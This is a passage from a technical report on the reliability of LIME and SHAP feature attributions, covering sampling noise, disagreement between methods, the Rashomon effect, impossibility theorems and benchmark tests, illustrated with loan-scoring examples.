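SHAP's change exceeded its noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the explanation's total size, LIME's change exceeded its noise in only one. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats on that scale.

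LIME's attribution of age always moved a little after binning, so without the noise measurement, binning would have seemed to affect it every time. In most conditions, though, a user comparing two ordinary runs could not have told the effect of binning from the effect of running LIME again. Binning may still have had an effect where the ratio is below 1, because Patel compared the binned and original data using the same random draws, which cancels much of the noise, while the noise measurement compared different draws.

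The feature rankings hardly changed. The median correlation between the original and binned rankings was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Two LIME runs on unchanged data agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.944. The numbers showed age becoming more or less important, but someone who read only the top three features would not have noticed. LIME's usual quality check would not have revealed this either, since the median R² of its surrogates stayed between 0.543 and 0.545.

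The predictions were also stable, with binning changing the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. Yet 45% to 94% of people, depending on the condition, kept their predicted class but had a change in SHAP's attribution for age that was larger than 95% of the changes due to noise.

This design can't show that SHAP is at fault, because binning changes the forest's inputs even though the forest stays the same. With three bins of equal width, the forest receives an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the forest with a binning step in front of it is the same as explaining the original forest for a person with the binned age, against background data with binned ages. The change in SHAP's explanation may therefore reflect a real difference in the forest's inputs.

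The experiment also doesn't show why LIME moved less. SHAP's attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so any change in the prediction must appear in the attributions. In LIME, the surrogate's intercept can absorb the change. This fits the finding that changes in SHAP's attribution to age were correlated with changes in the prediction (0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's mostly were not. But LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that binning creates, which may smooth them away, and its noise may hide real effects. In either of these last two cases, LIME would seem steadier only because its estimate is cruder. The experiment covers just one feature, one dataset and one type of classifier, so the ratios may be quite different elsewhere.

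### What the repairs remove

Most of the available repairs deal with differences between runs:

| Repair | Differences between runs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Shrink towards zero | Jumps between similar inputs, and dependence on settings |
| Exact TreeSHAP | Disappear | The same, including dependence on the background data |
| Deterministic LIME | Disappear | The same, with a possible loss of fit |
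| Tuning LIME for stability | Shrink | Dependence on how the user trades stability against fit |
| Uncertainty intervals | Remain, but the user can see them | Everything that the intervals do not cover |

The table omits the easiest repair, fixing the random seed, because it hides the variation without correcting the error. If the lender's software drew a single joining order and always used the same seed, it might report 0.3 for steady income every time, even though the correct value is 0.45.

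Deterministic LIME (DLIME) fits the surrogate to real training examples near the input instead of random copies. It selects these examples using clustering and a nearest-neighbour search. Repeated runs then agree exactly, but Visani and colleagues point out that the surrogate may fit the classifier badly in regions with few training examples. Unusual applicants, who may most need an explanation, are the most likely to be in such regions.

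*OptiLIME* (2020) keeps the random copies and looks for the most stable explanation, as measured by the VSI and CSI, that still fits the classifier well enough locally. It requires this fit because stability alone would favour settings that describe a very wide neighbourhood. The user still has to choose the minimum acceptable fit.

Another approach is to show the reader the noise by reporting intervals. Covert and Lee's method puts 95% intervals on KernelSHAP's attributions with almost no extra computation. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, give a range of plausible values for each attribution instead of a single number. If the intervals for two features overlap widely, a loan officer should not tell an applicant that one mattered more than the other. But an interval from repeated sampling holds only for the chosen kernel, bins and background. In the lender's case,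 enough samples would produce very narrow, non-overlapping intervals around 0.45 with one reference and 0.2625 with the other.

No repair of this kind makes an explanation correct. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, with an unlucky choice of bins, LIME can give a coefficient of zero to features that the classifier uses. Drawing more copies only makes the zeros more precise, and an analyst who computed the VSI and CSI or added intervals would find nothing wrong.

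The least stable explanation method can also be the most accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple enough to provide correct attributions for comparison. LIME was the least stable of the three, but its attributions were the closest to the correct ones on both measures of similarity.

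## When methods, or equally accurate classifiers, give different reasons

LIME and SHAP measure different things, so a loan officer who explains one decision with both may get two different lists of reasons, even after drawing enough samples to remove the noise from each. However many samples the officer draws, the reasons can also change when the lender retrains its classifier on the same data, because the new classifier may be just as accurate but work differently.

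### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

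Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose that two methods list these top four features for a loan decision:

- Method 1: income (+), debt (−), age (+), time in job (+)
- Method 2: income (+), debt (+), time in job (+), credit history (+)

| Measure | Features it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Those in both lists | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Those in the same position in both | 2 of 4 |
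| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign in both | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 1 of 4 |

Two more measures compare how the methods order any set of features that the user cares about, such as salary and credit score.

The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records from COMPAS, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but the data have only seven features, so any two lists of five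 must share at least three.

Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they used the same image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

### Different questions about the same score

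Methods can disagree even about a very simple classifier. Suppose a lender uses the score

f = 0.2 + 0.05 × (years in job) + 0.02 × (years of credit history)

An applicant with 2 years in her job and 15 years of credit history scores 0.6. The average applicant has 6 years and 14 years, and scores 0.78. Three standard methods give these attributions:

| Method | Years in job | Years of credit history | What the numbers measure |
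|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05 | 0.02 | The effect of one more year |
| Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.30 | Points earned, compared with zero years |
| SHAP | −0.20 | +0.02 | Points gained or lost, compared with the average applicant |

All six numbers are exactly right, but Gradient × Input ranks credit history first, while the gradient and SHAP rank the job first. The gradient for the job is positive because another year in it would help her, while the SHAP value is negative because she has fewer years than most applicants.

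Han and colleagues describe LIME and KernelSHAP as local approximations with different neighbourhoods. Their account also covers the four gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues tested. These methods fit a linear model to the classifier's slopes instead of its scores. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, and becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input towards zero, and becomes Gradient × Input when the scaling is very slight.

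This fits what Krishna and colleagues found on the COMPAS data. SmoothGrad consistently agreed with the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients with Gradient × Input, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a method is broken, though one of them may still be. Han and colleagues point out that LIME's software does not test its surrogate on copies held back from the fit, so the surrogate can overfit when there are few copies.

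They also propose a rule for choosing a method: if the classifier is linear, the method should be able to recover its formula. In the example, the gradient does this by returning the weights 0.05 and 0.02. That makes it a good choice for predicting the effect of a small change. But an applicant who wants to know why she scored below average needs the SHAP values, so people using the rule still have to decide what to ask.

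### How practitioners choose

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. For each pair of methods, they used the defendant for whom the two methods' rankings agreed best. Even so, participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants favoured KernelSHAP and rarely picked Gradient × Input. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the classifier. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, and could lead someone to reject one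 that correctly reveals a fault in the classifier.

Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described an arbitrary method or none, comes from these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree about it more, with an adjustable setting for how much they disagree. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is adequate. SHAP and equally weighted LIME agreed about the first lender's applicant, yet neither showed the interaction between income and debt.

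### Many good classifiers for the same data

Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which four people give different accounts of a killing, for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, define the Rashomon set as all models of a given kind that perform about as well as the best one. They illustrate it with data on loan applicants from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The last three columns show how many times larger each model's error becomes when someone scrambles a feature's values, so 1.00 means that the feature makes no difference:

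| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by less than the roughly two percentage points by which they vary between test sets. Yet revolving debt has the largest effect on the logistic regression's predictions and no effect on the additive model's.

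The same thing can happen within one type of model. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have a steady income (A), half have a low debt ratio (R), and the two coincide for 95% of people. Training with one random seed produces f₁, and training with another produces f₂:

f₁ = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.2R

f₂ = 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.4R

The two models give identical scores to the 95%. For the rest, one gives 0.6 where the other gives 0.4, so with a cut-off of 0.5 they make opposite decisions. If people with only a steady income repay as often as people with only a low debt ratio, the models are equally accurate. An applicant with both advantages scores 0.8 either way, but her SHAP explanations, with income's share first, are

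0.8 = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 (first seed)

0.8 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 (second seed)

Her main reason has changed from income to debt ratio, and both explanations are faithful to the model they describe.

### Why no single ranking fits them all

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this conflict has no complete solution. They consider rankings of features by their importance to a whole model, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and define three properties:

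- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This is unrelated to SHAP's completeness, which is about attributions adding up.)

For the proof, suppose that one model gives income more importance than debt ratio, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income higher for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model puts debt ratio higher, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts debt ratio higher.

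Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The proof assumes only that two models in the set order the features differently. Whether that is true depends on the data and the training method. They argue that the assumption holds when two correlated features play identical roles in the data and the training method treats them alike. Each order should then come up half the time.

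Caraker and colleagues need stronger assumptions to estimate how unequal the importance becomes. Boosted trees train in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on income, it captures much of the information that income shares with debt ratio, so later trees gain less from splitting on debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues assume a formula for how often the trees use each feature, and assume that importance is proportional to use. The favoured feature then gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.9 the ratio should be 5.3, but in their simulations the favoured feature got only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean can verify what follows from such assumptions, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them.

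The trees in a random forest train independently, so some favour income and others favour debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio therefore approaches 1 as the forest grows, though they did not test this. Even if they are right, two features with almost equal importance can still swap places in the ranking when someone retrains the forest, although the swap then means much less.

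In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved an earlier theorem on what attributions reveal about a single classifier. It covers methods that are complete in SHAP's sense and also linear, meaning that in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for typical neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. SHAP is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they describe the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

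### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, at least three of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. They found 52 unstable datasets (68%), including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

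A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, which need not include the most important feature. Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the top feature changes in 68% of the datasets, but their survey did not measure that. They also call 68% a lower bound, because 20 models can easily miss a pair that flips 10% of the time. But a dataset with many pairs has many chances of a false alarm. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. Among 20 independent pairs like that, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

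Two features can be highly correlated and still keep a stable ranking. In a set of breast cancer records, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In loan data from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. Caraker and colleagues use income and debt ratio as their main example of a ranking that amounts to a coin flip, but when they simulated this pair with a correlation of 0.99, the two features swapped places only 8% of the time.

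The flips also require some variation in training. Turning off the random sampling of rows and columns made all 50 boosted models identical, but training on different subsets of the data brought the flips back.

Individual explanations can also vary. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 refused applicants. For 43% of those applicants, the top reason for refusal differed between models.

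### Averaging and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's importance across them, and reporting a tie instead of ranking two features when the difference between them is too small to distinguish from noise. The lender can keep using its original classifier, since only the explanation changes. In one simulation, averaging across 25 models cut the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

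How many models are enough depends on the pair. Let Δ be the average difference in importance between two features and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. Caraker and colleagues calculate that keeping the flip rate to 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. If Δ is 0.35σ, 23 models are enough, but if it is 0.15σ, the number rises to about 120. The two measures of cell size in the cancer data are a case of the second kind, and their order still flipped 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. If two features are equally important on average, no number of models will put them in a meaningful order, and a tie is the correct answer.

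*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes a related approach, which gives credit to groups of features instead of single features. It proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. With group attributions, a lender could report that income and debt ratio together account for 0.3 of the applicant's score, which is true of both f₁ and f₂.

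Vascotto and colleagues average explanations from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. If one model predicts the other class, they first reverse the signs of its attributions. Averaging shrinks an attribution when its sign differs between models. An average near zero may therefore mean that the feature was unimportant in every model, or that it was important but pushed predictions in opposite directions, so a reader needs to see the spread as well as the average.

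### Explaining the deployed model or its alternatives

A serious objection to averaging is that one particular classifier refused the applicant, and the others had no part in the decision. Averaging the explanations from f₁ and f₂ gives income and debt ratio 0.15 each, which is wrong for both models. If the lender uses f₁, income contributed twice as much as debt ratio, even if that is only because of a random seed. Caraker and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, and that someone debugging a deployed model should report that model's SHAP values with a warning about instability.

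The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant asking why she was refused, an engineer looking for a fault and an auditor checking whether the current model uses a forbidden feature all need explanations of the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues recommend telling refused applicants that income and debt ratio are jointly the main factors. This explanation is stable when the model is retrained, but it could misdescribe the decision the lender made.

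Averages are better for claims that go beyond one model. A researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer should not publish a ranking that another random seed would reverse. The same applies to a bank describing a system it retrains every month, or a regulator assessing a training procedure rather than the latest model it produced. Equally accurate alternatives can also matter to an individual. The model f₁ approves an applicant with a steady income and a high debt ratio, while f₂ refuses her. If the lender uses f₂, an explanation of that model can correctly give the reason for her refusal, but it cannot show that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

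### Transparent models vary too

The Rashomon effect applies just as much to models that people can read directly. Rudin and colleagues describe a collection of the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data, which explain the same records in different readable ways. On the FICO data, a seven-leaf tree and an additive model with no interactions were both about 72% accurate. Sparse linear models, which tend to use only one feature from a correlated group, can be especially changeable.

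With a transparent model, the reader can at least see which feature the model uses, without estimating it from altered inputs. For small trees and some other simple models, software can also list all or a sample of the Rashomon set, so people can compare the alternatives before choosing one. Rudin and colleagues consider this an advantage because a user can look for a model that fits their knowledge of the subject or meets a fairness requirement, with little or no loss of accuracy.

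## What an explanation lets you conclude about the classifier

The size and sign of a SHAP value do not show how a classifier's score would change if a feature changed, even when the value is exact and the classifier has only one feature. This matters because people want to use explanations to predict what a classifier will do in other cases. For example, a loan applicant who sees a negative SHAP value for her income cannot conclude from it that a higher income would raise her score.

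### One feature, three classifiers

Suppose a lender scores people on a single feature x, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the score is f(x) = x, the average is 0.5, and an applicant at x = 0.5 gets an attribution of zero, although raising x would raise her score. If the score is f(x) = 1 − x, the average is still 0.5, and an applicant at x = 0.2 scores 0.8 and gets an attribution of +0.3, although raising x would lower her score.

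At x = 0.5, even the score and the attribution together don't reveal the direction:

| Classifier | Score at x = 0.5 | SHAP value | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0.5 | 0 | Score rises |
| f(x) = 1 − x | 0.5 | 0 | Score falls |
| f(x) = 0.5 for everyone | 0.5 | 0 | None |

The applicant's SHAP value can also change while the classifier stays the same around her. If f(x) = x still holds between 0.4 and 0.6 but everyone else gets a score of 0, the average falls to 0.1 and her SHAP value becomes +0.4. If everyone else gets a score of 1 instead, it becomes −0.4. A SHAP value depends on how the classifier scores people far from the applicant, whereas the effect of a small change depends only on the slope where she is.

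### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem that generalises this example to complete and linear attribution methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treated reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attributions and wants to know whether the score rises or falls as one feature changes within some range around the input. She may use any rule to infer the answer from the attributions.

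Two figures measure her rule: its lowest chance of being right across all classifiers whose score rises, and its lowest chance across all those whose score falls. Flipping a coin gives 50% and 50%, and always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%. By the theorem, the two figures never add up to more than 100%, so no rule guarantees more than guessing does. This holds even if she knows exactly what the two candidate behaviours near the input are and only has to choose between them.

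The theorem requires some background data outside the range in question, and one training example is enough. The class of possible classifiers must also be rich enough to include some with each of the two behaviours near the input that are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably sized neural networks with ReLU units, a common type that computes functions made of straight pieces, meet this second requirement. Linear formulas don't, and for them the attributions do identify the behaviour.

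The proof uses the same method as the one-feature example. Bilodeau and colleagues change the classifier's output far from the input to give the attribution any value they want. They can therefore give the same attribution to two classifiers, one that rises near the input and one that falls, and no rule can tell the two apart from the attribution. Using a smaller range around the input doesn't help SHAP, but if the range is small enough, a gradient correctly shows whether the score responds to a feature.

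A guarantee for every possible classifier is a strict standard, but attributions can also be unreliable on average. For the simple functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, there is an input and a background for which the attribution's sign disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wines, credit approvals, chess positions, bacterial proteins and abalone, and three were image collections. For 20 inputs per dataset, they raised and lowered individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted which direction gave the higher output. They also checked whether the features with large attributions were the ones the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every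 case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples close to the input did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

SHAP arguably doesn't measure what these tests check, but people do read its values as if it did. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

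### Asking the classifier directly

Anyone who can query the classifier can more simply change the input and run it again. The lender can find out what a higher income would do by raising the income on the application. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a basic version of this test for checking whether a feature matters near an input. The analyst tries random values of the feature within the range and reports an effect if any of them moves the score by more than a set amount. This never produces a false alarm. If there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks by a constant factor with each query.

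The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, given a suitable limit on the slope. Direct querying therefore works best when the user has a specific question, and is less helpful when they have a hundred features and don't know which to ask about.

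### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) asked what an explanation adds to the prediction. They start with all the classifiers that a reader considers possible. Learning an applicant's score rules out the classifiers that would give her a different score, and learning the explanation also rules out those that would produce a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it narrows what the reader can conclude about a random sample of other people, by ruling out at least one combination of scores for them that her score alone would allow.

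The lender gives 0.05 points for each year in a job. An applicant with 2 years, 4 fewer than the average of 6, had a SHAP value of −0.20 for this feature. A reader who knows the average and that the formula is linear can divide −0.20 by −4 to recover the 0.05. Doing the same for credit history gives her the whole formula, so she can work out anyone's score. If she doesn't know that the formula is linear, she can't infer the effect of even one more year.

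For classifiers more complex than a linear formula, Günther and colleagues proved three results about exact marginal SHAP values:

- For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP is uninformative.
- For additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth, SHAP is also uninformative.
- For trees with a known maximum depth, SHAP is informative.

An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with her. If every feature is continuous, like an income measured to any number of decimal places, nobody in a random sample shares a value with her. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a separate small region and give them any score, without changing the scores of the inputs that determine her SHAP values. It can then adjust scores elsewhere to keep the average the same. Her explanation is therefore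 compatible with every possible set of scores for the others. A tree of depth K can't do this for a large sample because it has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If it uses them all to fit the sample, it has none left to produce the required SHAP values.

The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each component's contribution exactly in such models. But it does so only at the applicant's own value, and a component made of deep trees can contribute a completely different amount at a value right next to it. Günther and colleagues proved that the result holds for any finite number of explanations.

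What helps is a guarantee about the classifier or about the explanation. They found the same pattern for other kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Becomes informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | The maximum depth |
| Gradient | All differentiable classifiers | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Counterfactual: another input that gets the opposite decision | Trees of any depth, and all continuous classifiers | That no closer input gets the opposite decision |
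| Anchor: a rule that the input satisfies, with the share of matching inputs that get the same decision | Trees of any depth, if the share is below 100% | The maximum depth |

Being "informative" is a weak requirement, however. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves, and its SHAP values are still informative under the theorem. Günther and colleagues call the property necessary but far from sufficient. The definition of "uninformative" lets the reader rule out only what is impossible. A reader with good reason to think that wildly jumping trees are unlikely could still learn something from an "uninformative" explanation. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future work.

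The assumption of continuous features matters too. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is informative for classifiers that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, as long as the data cover every cell. A table of yes/no features is similar, since many applicants share each answer. But when two features always have the same value, SHAP can become uninformative even on a grid, because the classifier's scores for impossible applicants, whose two values differ, can produce any attributions.

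Even without such a guarantee, if a feature's exact marginal SHAP value isn't zero, the classifier uses that feature for at least some inputs, because an unused feature always gets zero. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature can rely on this, although the classifier may use the feature only for inputs that don't resemble any real applicant. A value of zero doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature, as f(x) = x showed.

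### Tests against known answers

Theorems about all possible classifiers don't show how well LIME and SHAP work on ordinary ones. Researchers test this with models whose feature contributions they can calculate exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues did so on a small scale when they checked which words LIME recovered.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate functions. They first converted each method's output to a common form. For SHAP, they added back the average contribution that it subtracts, and for LIME, they multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value. The table gives the average cosine distance from the correct contributions, where 0 means the same proportions and 1 means no relation:

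| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| FICO credit | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | Additive neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Additive neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP is almost perfect on the tables, as the theory of additive models predicts. On 2,000 artificial models, every method did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer compared the combined credit of interacting features with their combined effect, so the way a method divided credit among those features did not affect the result. Exact SHAP values would pass that test, which suggests that SHAP's errors came from estimating the values.

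Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*. They used small ReLU networks trained on German credit records. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each, so software can extract the exact formula for any applicant. With 634 regions, LIME put only 13% of the top five features in the right position, and SHAP 19%. LIME and SHAP also agreed less with each other, with agreement on both position and sign falling from 82% with 11 regions to 24% with 634. The most complex networks were unrealistic, though, because overfitting began at about 150 regions.

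Sun and colleagues also tested additive models on ten datasets, and the rank correlation between KernelSHAP and the correct answer ranged from −0.01 to 0.77. This seems to contradict Carmichael and Scheirer's near-perfect scores. For an additive model, exact SHAP values equal the centred contributions, so a correlation near zero must come from estimation error or from a different definition of the correct answer. For the lender with f(x) = x and an applicant at 0.5, the slope is 1, the contribution is 0.5 and the centred contribution is 0. Whether SHAP is scored as right or wrong can depend on which of these the test treats as correct.

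Other tests avoid this problem by checking predictions. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explained the positive decisions of known rule-based models, then used only the explanations to classify new cases. Of the applicants who received a negative decision from the rules, 19.8% in the FICO data, 15.7% in the German credit data and 3.3% in a third set of loans still matched a LIME explanation of a positive decision. Meeting the conditions in a LIME explanation therefore did not guarantee approval.

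A surrogate can fit the classifier well near an input and still miss the classifier's score for the input itself, which is the score the user wants explained. In experiments on 16 datasets, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME sometimes fitted the classifier better than surrogates that had to match this score exactly, because LIME didn't have to match it.

### Large values for irrelevant features

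Marques-Silva and Huang argue that SHAP is wrong even when the software computes it exactly. They define a feature's relevance using logic instead of averages. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no superfluous features. Otherwise it is irrelevant to this decision.

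Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features. Rescaled to look like a lender's scores, it is:

| Steady income | Low debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 |
| yes | no | 0.7 |
| no | yes | 0.9 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

An applicant with steady income and low debt scores 0.7, as does anyone with steady income, whatever their debt. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.6. Steady income raises the expected score from 0.6 to 0.7 if it is added first, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7 if it is added after low debt. These effects cancel, so its SHAP value is zero. Low debt is credited with the whole 0.1 difference between her score and the average, even though her debt doesn't affect her score as long as she keeps her income.

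*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a classifier with four yes/no features as its main example. The classifier answers "yes" only if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. For an input with none of the four, it answers "no". Adding any one of features 2, 3 and 4 would change the answer, but adding feature 1 would not. Yet feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 that each of the others gets.

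Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 functions of four yes/no features that give more than one answer, with each function's 16 possible inputs. They reported mainly the share of functions with at least one problem input. The share of inputs, calculated from their counts, is much lower:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
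| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest value of all | 1.9% | 0.16% |

These are shares of all possible functions, most of which look nothing like a trained classifier, so they don't estimate how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

One can also defend the SHAP values themselves. Feature 1 is irrelevant only once the other three values are fixed. Across all inputs, its absence doubles the chance of a "yes" from 3/16 to 3/8, and its positive SHAP value correctly reflects that. Marques-Silva and Huang reject a similar argument based on the sign, because feature 1 plays no part in producing this "no" or in changing it. Both sides can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether an explanation should describe what fixes this decision or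 how the applicant differs from the average.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to several other objections. One was that the result might depend on using sets with nothing superfluous instead of the smallest possible sets, but most of the examples have only one such set, so the two definitions coincide. Another was that all the examples are yes/no functions. Létoffé and colleagues have since described continuous classifiers with a limited slope that show the same fault.

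Other researchers read the examples more narrowly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) treats them as showing that SHAP fails one natural condition, that a feature in none of these minimal sufficient sets should get a score of zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to the payoff. It keeps the Shapley formula but gives a subset of features a payoff of 1 if the subset guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, income then gets a score of 1 and debt gets 0. In the four-feature example, feature 1 gets 0 and the others get a third each. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead drops the Shapley value and combines only the minimal sufficient sets, since the Shapley formula also needs payoffs for other sets.

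The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They add up to 1, whatever the classifier's score, and have no sign. For this report's first lender, with a cut-off of 0.6, an applicant with all three advantages needs both income and low debt for approval. Each gets a corrected score of 0.5, even though losing her income would lower her score by more points than no longer having low debt. It is also hard to check whether a set of features guarantees a complex model's decision. The software that computes these scores, nuSHAP, can instead check a sample of inputs, but then the guarantee covers only that sample.

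Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure from 0 to 1, and concluded that there is essentially no correlation. Average similarity was low on many datasets, including 0.05 on one and 0 on handwritten digits, but it reached 0.70 on a small logic problem and 0.84 on iris flowers. Low agreement shows that the two scores measure different things, as their definitions already imply, but it doesn't show which is more useful.

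### Worst cases and ordinary use

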